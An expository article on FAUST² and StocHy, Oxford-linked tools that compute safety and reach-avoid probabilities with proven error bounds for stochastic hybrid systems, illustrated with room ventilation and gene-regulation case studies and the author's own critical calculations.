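# Formal abstraction and verification of stochastic hybrid systems at Oxford: FAUST² and StocHy

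## The question these tools answer and the group behind them

FAUST² and StocHy are free programs that calculate how likely a system with random disturbances is to stay within safe limits, or to reach a goal, over a set length of time. They also give a proven bound on the error in that probability. The programs handle stochastic hybrid systems, which are models whose state combines a discrete mode, such as "window open", with continuous variables, such as temperature, all of which can change at random. Researchers have used such models to study smart grids, medical devices and aircraft systems. Both programs belong to formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of a mathematical model instead of testing samples of its behaviour. They grew out of the work of Alessandro Abate, who leads the Oxford Control and Verification group (OXCAV) at the University of Oxford.

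### A room over 45 minutes

In *StocHy*, Cauchi, Degiorgio and Abate (2019) start with a single ventilated room. Its CO₂ level should stay between 405 and 540 parts per million (ppm) and its temperature between 18 and 24 °C for 45 minutes. The model uses 15-minute steps, so the horizon N, the number of steps over which the requirement must hold, is three. In each step, the ventilation and the draught from outside change both variables by a predictable amount, and the model adds a random disturbance with a bell-curve distribution.

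The transition kernel gives the probability distribution of the next state for each current state. Here that distribution is a bell curve centred on the state the room would reach through the air flows alone. The safe set is the permitted rectangle of CO₂ levels and temperatures. The safety probability, which many papers call probabilistic invariance, is the probability that the state is in the safe set at the start and after every step up to the horizon. The model includes the room's state only at minutes 0, 15, 30 and 45, so a spike to 600 ppm at minute 20 that has gone by minute 30 does not count as leaving the safe set.

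The size of the noise gives part of the answer. The disturbance to the CO₂ level has a standard deviation of about 40 ppm per step, and the safe band is 135 ppm wide. Even if the expected next level is exactly mid-band, the chance of landing inside is only about 91%. The probability of staying inside for three steps is therefore at most 0.91 cubed, or roughly 75%, wherever the room starts. Temperature matters less because its disturbance is half a degree in a band six degrees wide. But a ceiling of 75% is a long way from the actual probability for a room that starts at, say, 520 ppm and 19 °C. The chance of staying safe at each step depends on the room's state after the previous step, which is also random.

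Cauchi and colleagues have a larger version of the model that also accounts for occupants and windows. It has four modes, one for each combination of an empty or full room and open or closed windows. Occupants add CO₂ and heat, and an open window changes the flow of outside air. The modes follow a Markov chain, a finite set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them.

A discrete-time stochastic hybrid system combines these two kinds of change. At each step the model first draws the next mode at random, with probabilities that may depend on the current mode and the continuous variables. It then draws new values for the continuous variables from that mode's probability distribution. *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, by Abate, Prandini and colleagues (2008), gives a more general definition, in which a change of mode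 can trigger a separate random reset of the continuous variables, and different modes can have different numbers of variables. The definition also covers forced switches. If the probability of remaining in a mode is zero outside some region, the system has to change mode as soon as it leaves that region. However elaborate the model, the two draws combine into one transition kernel on pairs of mode and continuous values. The whole method relies on the resulting property that the next state depends on the present one and on nothing earlier.

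Often someone can also act on the system, for example by turning on a heater or a fan. A policy is a rule that chooses an action based on the current state or the history, and a Markov decision process (MDP) is a Markov chain in which the chosen action affects the transition probabilities. Verification computes the probability for a system as it stands, and synthesis looks for the policy that maximizes the probability.

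Safety is the simplest requirement. The other common one is reach-avoid, which concerns the probability of reaching a target region without first leaving the safe set. For example, a cold room should warm up to 21 °C without the CO₂ level first exceeding its limit. Researchers write such requirements in PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic), a formal language that can express, for instance, that the system stays in the safe set for N steps with probability at least 0.9.

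### Working backwards from the last step

The 2008 paper also showed how to characterise the safety probability exactly. Write $A$ for the safe set, $T$ for the transition kernel and $\mathbf{1}_A(s)$ for the function that equals 1 if the state $s$ is in $A$ and 0 otherwise. Let $V_k(s)$ be the probability of being in the safe set at every step from $k$ to $N$, given that the system is in state $s$ at step $k$. Then

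$$V_N(s) = \mathbf{1}_A(s)$$

$$V_k(s) = \mathbf{1}_A(s)\int V_{k+1}(s')\,T(ds' \mid s), \qquad k = N-1, \dots, 0$$

and $V_0(s)$ is the safety probability from the starting state $s$.

The first line deals with the last step. No time remains, so the system succeeds if it is in the safe set and fails if it is not. The second line goes back one step at a time. If the state is already outside $A$, the factor in front makes the value zero, since a later return does not repair the violation. If the state is inside, the integral takes every possible next state $s'$, looks up the probability of surviving from there, and averages these values with the weights that the kernel gives. (With several modes, the integral includes a sum over them.)

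In the room, $V_3$ is 1 everywhere in the rectangle. $V_2$ is the chance that one more step lands inside. For CO₂ alone, that chance is 91% if the expected next level is mid-band and about 50% if it is 540 ppm, the upper limit. $V_1$ is the average of $V_2$ over where the next step may land, so a landing in the middle of the band counts for more than one near its edge. Averaging $V_1$ in the same way gives $V_0$.

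The proof uses the product of the indicators $\mathbf{1}_A$ over all the steps of a trajectory. This product is 1 if the trajectory stays safe throughout and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is the safety probability. Because each state depends only on the one before, the expectation can be computed one step at a time, starting with the last.

The exact characterisation still has to be evaluated to give a number. Even $V_2$ needs the area under a piece of a bell curve, which has no elementary formula, though statistics packages can compute it. $V_1$ is harder because it multiplies that function by another bell curve and integrates over a bounded region. Without the boundaries, a linear model with Gaussian noise would stay Gaussian and the calculation would be easy. But the safe set cuts off the tails at every step, and the result has no standard form. Abate, Katoen and colleagues call an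 explicit solution "generally impossible to find" in *A two-step scheme for approximate model checking of stochastic hybrid systems*. That leaves N rounds of numerical integration, each of which needs the previous function at all of the infinitely many points in the safe set.

A finite Markov chain avoids this difficulty because the integral becomes a sum, each $V_k$ becomes a list of numbers, and each step of the recursion multiplies a matrix by that list. Model checkers such as PRISM and Storm, which compute whether or with what probability a finite model satisfies a formal property, can do this for chains with a great many states. This makes it attractive to replace the continuous system with a finite one.

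When there are actions to choose from, the recursion takes the action with the highest value at each state and step. These best actions together form a maximally safe policy, which always exists if the number of actions is finite. Abate and colleagues tried this in 2008 on two rooms that shared heating, with only one room heated at a time and an outside temperature of 6 °C. Both rooms had to stay between 17.5 and 22 °C for 600 minutes, divided into 60 steps. A command to change mode worked with probability 0.8, did nothing with probability 0.1, and sent the system into the wrong mode with probability 0.1. Under the best policy, most of the simulated temperatures drifted towards the middle of the range, and those that left it had started close to the edge. The best action at a given pair of temperatures hardly changed until the last few steps, so a single fixed rule would have done nearly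 as well as a separate rule for each of the 60 steps.

### Simulation, discretisation and abstraction

Simulation is the quickest way to estimate the probability of staying in the safe set. Cauchi and colleagues ran the four-mode room 5,000 times over eight simulated hours, which took 48.6 seconds on a laptop. They used the runs to plot how the variables spread out, but the share of such runs that stay in the safe set also estimates the safety probability. With 5,000 runs, the usual 95% margin is at most about 1.4 percentage points either way, though an unlucky sample can produce a larger error. Halving the margin takes four times as many runs. The estimate also holds only for the simulated starting conditions and policy, whereas the recursion covers every starting state at once and can also find the policy. Simulation does, however, cope well with many variables. Cauchi (2019) makes a similar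 comparison in *Automatic Verification of Stochastic Processes*, noting that exhaustive checking is more accurate but needs more memory, and that the number of states can explode.

Ordinary discretisation lays a grid over the continuous variables and solves the recursion on the grid points. The result converges to the true probability as the grid gets finer, but the error for any particular grid is unknown. Refining the grid until the third decimal stops changing is persuasive, but it doesn't prove that the result is accurate. The published results for the two heated rooms have this limitation, since they report probability levels up to 0.97 with no error figure. Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and Abate (2013), in *Adaptive and Sequential Gridding Procedures*, make the same criticism of earlier work that approximated continuous-time systems by Markov chains, and say that their own method differs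 by quantifying the error.

Abstraction also begins with a grid, and the arithmetic can look identical to that of standard discretisation. Each cell becomes one state of a finite Markov chain or MDP. Abstraction adds a theorem that bounds the difference between the probability on the finite model and the true one. In their survey *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, Lavaei, Soudjani and colleagues (2021) treat this difference as fundamental, describing standard discretisation as a way of running an algorithm and an abstraction as a simpler model whose results carry over formally to the original.

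Suppose the finite model gives a safety probability of 0.90 with a proven error of 0.03. The true value then lies between 0.87 and 0.93, so the system meets a requirement of 0.85 but not one of 0.95. A requirement of 0.88 stays undecided until a finer grid reduces the error. Abate, Katoen and colleagues account for the error by requiring a higher safety level of the finite chain than of the original system, with a gap large enough to cover it.

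A guaranteed error bound that holds for every starting state has to allow for the worst one, so it usually overstates the real error, sometimes so much that the bound is useless. The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of continuous variables. Much of the work behind FAUST² and StocHy went into these two problems.

### From Berkeley and Delft to Oxford

The theory is older than the Oxford group. Saurabh Amin, Abate and Shankar Sastry, then at Berkeley, proposed the model in 2006 with Maria Prandini in Milan and John Lygeros in Patras, in *Reachability Analysis for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*. Their work led to the 2008 paper by Abate, Prandini, Lygeros and Sastry. The 2006 paper won the "Test of Time" award of its conference, Hybrid Systems: Computation and Control, in 2024.

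Abate then moved to Delft University of Technology. Most of FAUST², which implements the theory in software, dates from his time there, as does the paper with Joost-Pieter Katoen, a specialist in model checking at Aachen. FAUST² is an Oxford tool mainly through Abate. *FAUST²* (Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani, Gevaerts and Abate, 2014) lists the first two authors at Delft and Abate at both Oxford and Delft. The tool implements algorithms from *Formal Abstractions for Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Systems*, the thesis that Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani (2014), who also publishes as Sadegh Soudjani, defended at Delft that November with Abate as one of two supervisors.

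Nathalie Cauchi wrote StocHy at Oxford during a four-year doctorate in OXCAV, and Kurt Degiorgio of the software company Diffblue co-authored the tool paper. StocHy's *Stochastic Hybrid Systems tool* page credits FAUST² as the inspiration for one of its two methods, and Morteza Lahijanian and Luca Laurenti for the other, which works with ranges of probabilities. Cauchi was interested in buildings, and she based her models on a year of readings from temperature and CO₂ sensors in two teaching rooms in the Oxford computer science department. The controllers she computed never ran in a real building, for reasons of safety and time.

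OXCAV now describes its field as "safe AI and assured autonomy". It lists the analysis of stochastic hybrid systems among its highlights, along with certified decision-making and applications in energy and systems biology. It also draws on Bayesian inference, reinforcement learning and game theory. Its recent papers include work on errors in inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour, and on game models of safety evaluations for deployed AI. The group says it studies models "built from first principles or learnt from data". Models learnt from data are harder for the older tools to handle, because the 2008 recursion needs a transition kernel specified in advance.

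## Building a finite model with a known error: FAUST²

FAUST² takes a user-supplied formula for the transition kernel and a box-shaped safe set. From these it builds a finite Markov chain and computes an upper bound on the error. The construction comes from *Approximate model checking of stochastic hybrid systems* (Abate, Katoen and colleagues, 2010). Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and Abate tightened the error bound in their 2013 paper, which ends with a plan to turn the theory into software.

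### From cells to a Markov chain

The procedure first divides the safe set into cells that don't overlap. In the ventilated room, cells of 5 ppm by a quarter of a degree would divide the permitted rectangle into 27 × 24 = 648 pieces. A system with several modes gets a separate grid for each mode.

Each cell then needs one representative point. The centre is a natural choice, though the theory allows any point in the cell. To find the transition probabilities out of a cell, place the system at its representative point $z$ and integrate the kernel over every cell in turn:

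$$P(z,z') = \int_{A_{z'}} t(s' \mid z)\,ds'$$

Here $t$ is the probability density of the next state and $A_{z'}$ is the cell with representative point $z'$. If the noise is Gaussian and acts independently on each variable, the integral over a box is a product of differences between values of the cumulative normal distribution. Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and Abate also considered triangular cells and their higher-dimensional analogues, which are common in the numerical solution of differential equations. They chose boxes because integrating a probability distribution over the other shapes takes a lot of computation.

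The 648 probabilities out of a cell add up to less than one, since the room's state may also leave the permitted rectangle. The missing probability goes to one extra state, which stands for everything outside the safe set. This state is absorbing, meaning the chain can never leave it. The model of the room is now a chain with 649 states.

The backward recursion then runs on this chain and produces one safety probability per cell, which FAUST² assigns to every starting state in the cell. The computed safety probability is therefore piecewise constant, while the true one varies smoothly across the safe set.

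### Why the errors add up

If the integrals are exact, the only error comes from replacing the state with the centre of its cell, at the start and after every step. For example, the chain uses 502.5 ppm for a room at 504 ppm. The size of the error depends on how quickly the distribution of the next state changes as the current state moves within a cell.

The theory assumes that the density has a finite Lipschitz constant $h$, a bound on this rate of change:

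$$|t(s' \mid s) - t(s' \mid z)| \le h\,\lVert s - z\rVert \quad \text{for all } s, z, s' \text{ in } A$$

Let $\delta$ be the largest cell diameter and $L(A)$ the volume of the safe set. Then, for every starting state in the safe set,

$$|\text{true safety probability} - \text{computed one}| \le N\,h\,\delta\,L(A)$$

The proof takes a few lines. Write $W_k$ for the staircase function that the chain gives at step $k$, and let $z$ be the representative point of the cell containing $s$. Since $W_k(s) = W_k(z)$, the error splits into two parts:

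$$|V_k(s) - W_k(s)| \le |V_k(s) - V_k(z)| + |V_k(z) - W_k(z)|$$

The first part is the error from replacing $s$ with $z$. Because $V_{k+1}$ never exceeds 1, this error is at most the integral of $|t(s' \mid s) - t(s' \mid z)|$ over the safe set, and so at most $h\,\delta\,L(A)$. The second part is the difference between the true recursion and the chain when both start from $z$. Both average the values at step $k+1$ with the same weights, so this difference is no larger than the worst error at step $k+1$. Each step back in time therefore adds at most $h\,\delta\,L(A)$ to the worst error. At step $N$ there is no error, since both functions equal 1 throughout the safe set, so after $N$ steps back the error is at most $N\,h\,\delta\,L(A)$.

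The weights in the second part add up to the probability of staying in the safe set for one more step. If that probability is at most $M$ from every state, and $M$ is below 1, the old error is multiplied by at most $M$ at each step. Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and Abate (2015), in *Quantitative Approximation of the Probability Distribution of a Markov Process*, use this to replace $N$ with $1 + M + \dots + M^{N-1}$. For the CO₂ band, where $M$ is about 0.91, this would replace 10 with about 6.8 when $N = 10$.

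When there are several modes, the density within a mode, the probabilities of switching mode, and the distribution of the continuous variables after a switch can all change inside a cell. In the bound of Abate and colleagues, each has its own Lipschitz constant, and a weighted sum of the three constants replaces $h\,L(A)$.

### What an error of 0.1 costs

A one-variable system shows how many cells the bound demands (the figures are the author's own calculation). Let $x' = 0.8x + w$, where $w$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma = 0.2$. The safe set is the interval from −1 to 1 and the horizon is ten steps. The density changes fastest one standard deviation away from its peak, which gives

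$$h = \frac{0.8}{\sigma^2\sqrt{2\pi e}} \approx 4.84$$

With $L(A) = 2$, the bound is $10 \times 4.84 \times 2 \times \delta \approx 96.8\,\delta$. An error bound of 0.1 therefore requires about 1,940 cells, each about 0.00103 wide, and a laptop can easily handle a chain of that size.

Two independent copies of the system, both required to stay between −1 and 1, show how the grid grows with dimension, although one could solve them separately and multiply the answers. The Lipschitz constant rises to about 9.65, the volume of the safe set doubles to 4, and the diameter of a square cell is its diagonal. Keeping the error at 0.1 takes about 10,900 cells along each axis, or about 120 million in total. At eight bytes per entry, the full table of transition probabilities would fill more than 100 petabytes.

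Much of this cost comes from one crude step in the proof, which multiplies the largest possible difference between two densities by the volume of the whole safe set. Two bell curves with slightly different centres differ that much only in small regions. Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and Abate therefore also give a bound that integrates the difference itself:

$$\int_A |t(s' \mid s) - t(s' \mid \tilde s)|\,ds' \le H \quad \text{for all } s, \tilde s \text{ in the same cell}$$

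The total error is then at most $N H$. In the one-variable example, $H$ is about $3.19\,\delta$, and 640 cells are enough. The two-variable version needs about 815,000 cells, roughly 150 times fewer than before, but a third variable would bring the number to about 1.35 billion.

Even the tighter bound may far exceed the real error. The 2015 paper has a similar one-variable system, with noise of 0.1 and a safe set from 0 to 1. On a grid of about 14,000 cells, its Lipschitz bound for ten steps was 0.014. A second computation ran forwards in time, using a chain that averages over each cell instead of starting from its centre, and its answer differed from the first by only about 0.000001. This agreement isn't proof, because two approximations on the same grid could both be wrong, but it suggests that the bound was thousands of times too large.

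The forward calculation has its own error bound, which was worse for this system, at 0.056. With a factor of 1.2 instead of 0.8, the state tends to drift away from zero, and the forward bound was better, at 0.008 against 0.020.

### The choices a user makes

FAUST² runs in MATLAB, and users operate it through a window with menus and text boxes. The user enters the model, the safe set, the number of steps and the largest acceptable error. A linear model with Gaussian noise can be entered as a few matrices. A nonlinear Gaussian model requires a formula for the drift and the noise, and any other model requires the full density. Before starting, the program estimates the running time and prompts the user to confirm.

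The main choice is between a uniform and an adaptive grid. A uniform grid uses one global Lipschitz constant, which describes how fast the density changes, for the entire safe set. The program can calculate the cell size directly from the error bound, but the region where the density changes fastest determines the size of every cell. An adaptive grid starts coarse and uses a local constant for each cell. FAUST² halves cells with large errors along their longest edge until the overall error bound meets the target.

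FAUST² has two adaptive options. The first computes a constant for every pair of departure and arrival cells, and splits only the cell with the largest error each time. It gives the smallest chain, but the program may have to update the errors of many other cells after a single split. The second keeps one constant per departure cell and splits every cell above the threshold at once. It produces more cells but is usually faster on large problems. In the 2013 benchmarks, on randomly generated linear systems with two to four variables, the adaptive grid always needed fewer cells than the uniform one for the same error bound.

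Splitting a cell reduces its diameter less as the number of variables grows. Cutting a square in half reduces its diameter by 21%, but cutting a six-dimensional cube in half reduces it by only 6%.

Another menu sets how the program computes transition probabilities and errors. The default integrates the density over each cell. A quicker option multiplies the density at the representative point by the cell's volume, which requires the density to be smooth in the next state as well as the current one. The slowest option compares the highest and lowest density in each cell and needs no continuity assumption.

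The units of the variables also affect the bound, but not the chain. Suppose one variable ranges over 13 units and another over 0.1. The first determines the cell diameter and the second may determine the Lipschitz constant, so both factors in the bound can be large. Rescaling the variables to comparable ranges before building the grid removes much of this artificial error.

If the user can control the system, FAUST² also divides the range of inputs into cells and produces an MDP. The error per step becomes $2(h_s\delta_s + h_u\delta_u)L(A)$, where the subscripts $s$ and $u$ refer to states and inputs. The program then computes a policy whose safety probability is within a known distance of the highest possible.

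FAUST² does the calculation itself for plain safety and reach-avoid questions. For other properties, the user can label regions of the state space and export the chain or MDP to PRISM or to MRMC, another model checker.

### A cooled room

The test case in *FAUST²* (Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani, Gevaerts and Abate, 2015) is a room cooled by circulating water. The model includes the air temperature, the water temperature and a valve that can be anywhere between closed and fully open. The air has to stay between 19.7 and 20.3 °C and the water between 4.7 and 5.3 °C for three time steps. With a uniform grid and a permitted error of 0.5, the program built an MDP with 144 states and 33 inputs. Building it and finding the best policy took 3.5 minutes on a 12-core machine, compared with an estimate of 5.2 minutes.

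The run produced a complete valve policy, but an error of 0.5 is very large for a probability. If the computed value were 0.7, the true value could be anywhere between 0.2 and 1.

A second run modelled two rooms, with three continuous variables and two valves. It took 26.2 minutes and produced 45 states and 64 inputs, with computed safety probabilities between roughly 10% and 26%. The permitted error was 12, which is too large to guarantee anything about the rooms, since probabilities lie between 0 and 1. The authors chose this value to keep the adaptive grid coarse enough for a picture to show how it adapts, and they note that a smaller error would probably take longer.

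The paper also says that the technique can handle models with at least six continuous variables, more than competing gridding methods of the time. The 2013 benchmarks reached six variables, with error thresholds from 0.3 to 1. But the noise had a standard deviation of 1 in every variable, and the safe set ran only from −1 to 1. The chance that all six variables land in the safe set is at most about 10% per step, so the chance of staying there for ten steps is at most about one in nine billion (author's calculation). An estimate with an error of up to 0.3 adds nothing to this bound. The benchmarks are therefore evidence about the gridding algorithm's speed, but provide little evidence about whether it can answer a six-variable safety question.

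### When the bound exceeds one

Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so an error bound of 1 or more carries no information. The program can still finish normally and draw a plausible map of safety probabilities when the bound is this large.

Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and Abate encountered the problem in 2013 with a model of gene regulation. In the model, a gene switches on and off, and when active it produces messenger RNA, which produces a protein. They asked whether the concentrations of active gene, RNA and protein would all stay within 10% of their usual levels for ten steps. The protein's safe range was 13 units wide, while the other two ranges were about 0.1 and 0.2 wide. The table gives the error bounds from two coarse grids.

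| How the bound measures change within a cell | 64 cells, global constant | 64 cells, local constants | 41 nearly cubic cells, local constants | Time for 64 cells, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steepest slope times cell diameter | 7,095 | 1,577 | 90.3 | 3 minutes |
| The same after rescaling | 1,377 | 283 | 42.4 | 3 minutes |
| Slope along each axis times cell width along it | 799 | 167 | 33.5 | 3 minutes |
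| Highest minus lowest density | 231 | 48.6 | 24.1 | 6 minutes |
| Integrated difference between densities | 13.6 | 13.5 | 7.8 | 17.9 hours |

The choice of formula changes the bound by a factor of more than 500 on the same 64 cells. The shape of the cells also matters, since 41 nearly cubic cells did better than 64 elongated ones. The best bound for the 64 cells, 13.5, is less impressive than it looks, because the integrated difference between two probability densities is at most 2, so this bound cannot exceed 20 over ten steps on any grid.

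These grids were deliberately coarse, to bring out the differences between the formulas. The variables were then rescaled, and the adaptive algorithm ran until the grid had 15,236 cells. The slope-based bound was 7.68, and recomputing it from the highest and lowest densities lowered it to 1.94, which is still uninformative. The computed safety probabilities were between about 0.001 and 0.0015. Confirming a number that small would require an error bound nearly 2,000 times lower. If the bound falls in proportion to the width of the cells, a three-variable grid would need around 100 trillion cells (author's calculation).

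They also tried a simpler model, in which two modes, active and inactive, replace the concentration of active gene. With only two continuous variables left, the adaptive algorithm built a grid of 3,504 cells in 87 seconds, but the best error bound was 5.21. This bound covers only the error from dividing the simpler model into cells, and there is no bound on the error from simplifying the original model.

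### What the guarantee assumes

The bound holds for the kernel that the user enters, so it does not cover errors in the assumed noise or air flow. The safe set must be bounded, because $L(A)$ would otherwise be infinite. To export a model with an unlimited range, the user first restricts the range to a box and treats everything outside it as one absorbing state.

The horizon must also be finite, and a longer one needs more cells to keep the same error. Going from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the number of cells by 10 with one variable and by 100 with two. Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and colleagues hoped to add bounds for unlimited horizons, among other extensions.

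The density also has to be reasonably smooth. Local constants can still be used if a jump lies on the boundary between cells, and the integrated bound can be used when jumps lie elsewhere. A variable with no noise of its own is a bigger problem, because its next value has no density. The 2015 version of FAUST² does not handle models with such variables.

Very small noise causes a similar problem because a narrow bell curve has steep sides. In the two-variable example, halving the noise multiplies the Lipschitz constant by eight and the number of cells by 64, from 120 million to more than 7 billion. The method therefore needs far more cells to prove that a less noisy system is safe, even though such a system is often easier to keep safe.

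## Computing lower and upper probabilities: StocHy

FAUST² computes one safety probability for each cell and a separate error bound that grows with every time step. StocHy includes a second method, which uses an interval Markov decision process (IMDP), an MDP with a lower and an upper limit for each transition probability. The method carries these ranges through the recursion to compute lower and upper bounds on the safety probability, and the gap between them is the error. Cauchi, Laurenti and colleagues (2019) showed how to build an IMDP for linear systems with Gaussian noise in *Efficiency through Uncertainty*.

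### A range for each transition

The chance of moving from one cell to another depends on where in the first cell the system starts. FAUST² uses the chance from a single representative point. The IMDP method looks for the smallest and largest chance over all starting points in the cell:

$$\check P(q,q') = \min_{x \in q} T(q' \mid x), \qquad \hat P(q,q') = \max_{x \in q} T(q' \mid x)$$

Here $T(q' \mid x)$ is the probability that the next state lies in cell $q'$ if the current state is $x$.

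In the one-variable system $x' = 0.8x + w$ from the previous section, with a noise standard deviation of 0.2, the chance of moving from the cell between 0.5 and 0.6 to the cell between 0.4 and 0.5 depends on the starting point (author's calculation). The expected next value ranges from 0.40 to 0.48. The chance of landing in the target cell is highest, at 19.7%, when the expected value is at the cell's centre, and lowest, at 19.1%, when the system starts from 0.5. The IMDP therefore stores the range from 0.191 to 0.197. As in FAUST², one extra state represents everything outside the safe set, and the limits on moving to it are the smallest and largest chances of leaving the safe set.

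With several variables, the search for these extremes could be slow. The method therefore rotates and rescales the state space so that the noise acts independently and equally strongly on each new variable, then lays the grid in the new coordinates. The probability of landing in a cell is then a product of one-variable terms, and its logarithm is a concave function of the expected next state. A concave function has no local peaks below its maximum, so standard optimisation software can find the maximum reliably. The minimum is always at a corner of the starting cell.

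These limits are exact for each pair of cells, but the starting point with the highest chance of reaching one neighbour may have the lowest chance of reaching another. The IMDP therefore allows combinations of probabilities that no single starting point would produce, which makes the final gap wider than necessary.

### The worst and best cases

Suppose a cell has three possible successors, with safety probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0 for the remaining steps (the author's own example). The lower limits on the transition probabilities sum to 0.75, which leaves 0.25 to distribute. In the worst case, as much of this as possible goes to the least safe successor, then to the next least safe. In the best case, the distribution starts with the safest successor.

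| Safety probability from the successor | Range of the transition probability | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.05 to 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| **Weighted average** | | **0.57** | **0.73** |

The safety probability from this cell is therefore between 0.57 and 0.73. In the full recursion each successor has its own lower and upper value, and the two calculations run separately:

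$$\check p_k(q) = \min_{\gamma} \sum_{q'} \gamma(q')\,\check p_{k+1}(q'), \qquad \hat p_k(q) = \max_{\gamma} \sum_{q'} \gamma(q')\,\hat p_{k+1}(q')$$

In both formulas $\gamma$ runs over all sets of transition probabilities that respect the limits and add up to one.

The true safety probability lies between the two results. For any starting point in the cell, the real transition probabilities are one of the permitted choices of $\gamma$. So if the lower values at step $k+1$ are correct, the real average cannot fall below the minimum, and the same argument works for the maximum. The upper bound requires the cell boundaries to follow the edges of the regions named in the requirement. If they don't, the lower bound still holds, but the upper bound needs an extra calculation.

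Both results are averages of numbers between 0 and 1, with weights that add up to one, so they stay between 0 and 1 and the gap between them can never exceed 1. The FAUST² bound can exceed 1 because it adds a fixed amount at every step, whatever the probabilities are. Lower and upper probabilities 0.95 apart would still be nearly useless, but the gap can shrink as the horizon gets longer. In a two-variable test in *Efficiency through Uncertainty*, the system was increasingly unlikely to stay in its box, so both probabilities fell towards zero and the gap closed. The FAUST² bound kept rising on the same problem.

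Because of this behaviour, StocHy can handle requirements with no time limit by repeating the recursion until the values converge. When there are actions to choose from, the lower-bound calculation picks the one with the best worst case, as in a game against an opponent who sets the transition probabilities within their limits. The resulting policy satisfies the requirement on the original system with at least the lower-bound probability.

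### Running StocHy

A StocHy user writes a short C++ file. For each mode, the file contains a matrix for how the current values affect the next ones, a constant offset, and a matrix for the noise. A table gives the probabilities of switching between modes. The user can also load all of this from a MATLAB file.

The file then sets the horizon and the task, which is either to verify a safety or reach-avoid property or to find the best policy for one. A number selects one of three engines: 1 for simulation, 2 for the FAUST² method, rewritten in C++, and 3 for the IMDP method. The simulation engine also needs starting conditions, and produces histograms of the variables at each step. The FAUST² engine takes the same main settings as the original program. The IMDP engine normally takes a cell size and reports the error afterwards. The user can instead set a target error, and StocHy then keeps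 splitting the cells whose gap is too wide.

Only the FAUST² and IMDP engines give guarantees. The FAUST² engine suits a continuous range of inputs and a limited number of steps. The IMDP engine requires a finite list of actions, but it can also give a guarantee over an unlimited horizon, which the user requests by setting the horizon to −1.

### The ventilated room again

Cauchi and colleagues compared the methods on the two-variable ventilated room, again over three steps. They first rescaled the CO₂ level so that both variables had the same range, and used uniform grids throughout. They recorded any error bound above 1 as 1.

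| States | FAUST² error | IMDP error | FAUST² in MATLAB | FAUST² in C++ | IMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 576 | 1 | 0.236 | 187 s | 51 s | 87 s |
| 1,089 | 1 | 0.174 | 629 s | 78 s | 388 s |
| 2,304 | 1 | 0.121 | 2,633 s | 166 s | 1,553 s |
| 3,481 | 1 | 0.098 | 7,524 s | 946 s | 3,623 s |
| 4,225 | 0.900 | 0.089 | 10,023 s | 3,314 s | 4,855 s |

For the same number of states, the IMDP method was always slower than the C++ version of FAUST², because it has to find a minimum and a maximum for every pair of cells. On the finest grid it took about one and a half times as long, but its error was ten times smaller. Users usually want a certain accuracy rather than a certain number of states, and the coarsest IMDP reached an error of 0.236 in 87 seconds, while FAUST² in C++ took 55 minutes to reach 0.900.

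The table compares guarantees, and the actual FAUST² errors may again have been far smaller.

An error of 0.089 is good enough for some decisions, but reducing it takes much more computing time. In these results, the IMDP error falls in proportion to cell width, and the running time grows with the square of the number of states. If both trends continued, an error of 0.01 would require about 336,000 states and nearly a year on the same laptop (author's calculation).

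In a second case study, the user controls which of two modes the system is in. The aim is to reach a green region, with no time limit, without first entering a purple one. StocHy built an IMDP with 2,410 states and found a policy in 27 minutes, with a maximum error of 0.21. The highest success probability was 1, but this is not very informative because a system that starts in the green region has already succeeded.

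The authors attribute the larger error to the noise in one mode, which affects the two variables jointly. StocHy therefore had to rotate the grid for that mode, and the tilted cells no longer lined up with the coloured regions. Cells that straddle a region's edge have to count against the policy, so StocHy treats partly purple cells as purple but doesn't treat partly green cells as green.

### The claim of twelve variables

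StocHy's most striking result is for a model with 12 continuous variables, twice as many as in the FAUST² benchmarks. The model consists of independent copies of the one-variable system above, and the requirement is that every variable stays between −1 and 1 forever. StocHy's IMDP had 8,190 states, took 21,134 seconds (almost six hours) and gave an error of $4.89 \times 10^{-8}$.

The answer to this question is zero, and it needs no computation because Gaussian noise has no maximum size. Even from the exact centre of the box, each variable has about a one in 1.7 million chance of jumping out in the next step, and the chance is higher from anywhere else. Over an unlimited number of steps, the system is therefore certain to leave. *Efficiency through Uncertainty* makes the same point about its own two-variable system to explain why the gap closes.

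Cauchi and colleagues do not discuss the computed probabilities in this case study because its purpose was to test scaling. They attribute the small error to tight bounds and to the model's tendency to return to the centre. But when the true probability is zero everywhere, a tiny gap between the bounds means only that the upper bound is also roughly zero. It is little evidence of accuracy for intermediate probabilities.

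A limited horizon would give a different result for the same system (author's calculation). The paper specifies cells one unit wide, so a cell can stretch from the centre of the box to a corner. All 12 variables are almost certain to stay inside the box for one step if they start at the centre, but the probability is about 0.13 if they start at the corner. Valid bounds for that cell would therefore have to be at least 0.87 apart after a single step.

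*Efficiency through Uncertainty* reports a similar test with a limit of 50 steps and up to 11 variables. In each step, every variable changes sign, shrinks by 5% and receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. With two variables and four cells, the reported error is 0.030, which is hard to reconcile with such a coarse grid. One cell again runs from the centre to a corner. From the corner, the system stays in the box for the first step with probability 0.48, but from the centre it stays for all 50 steps with probability at least 0.82 (author's calculation), so the lower and upper bounds for this cell must differ by at least 0.34. Either the cells were not the ones described or the reported error measures something other than the difference between the bounds.

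The method still scales exponentially with the number of variables. In StocHy's test, each extra variable roughly doubles the number of states, from 4,094 with 11 variables to 8,190 with 12, and nearly quadruples the running time. At that rate, 15 variables would take about 12 days. The test used only about two cells along each axis, and with ten, a 12-variable model would have a trillion cells.

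### Results from the ARCH competition

The yearly "friendly competition" of the ARCH workshop (Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems) is a better test. Developers apply their tools to shared problems and publish a joint report. The competition is not fully independent, because Abate helps organise the category for stochastic models and developers usually run their own tools.

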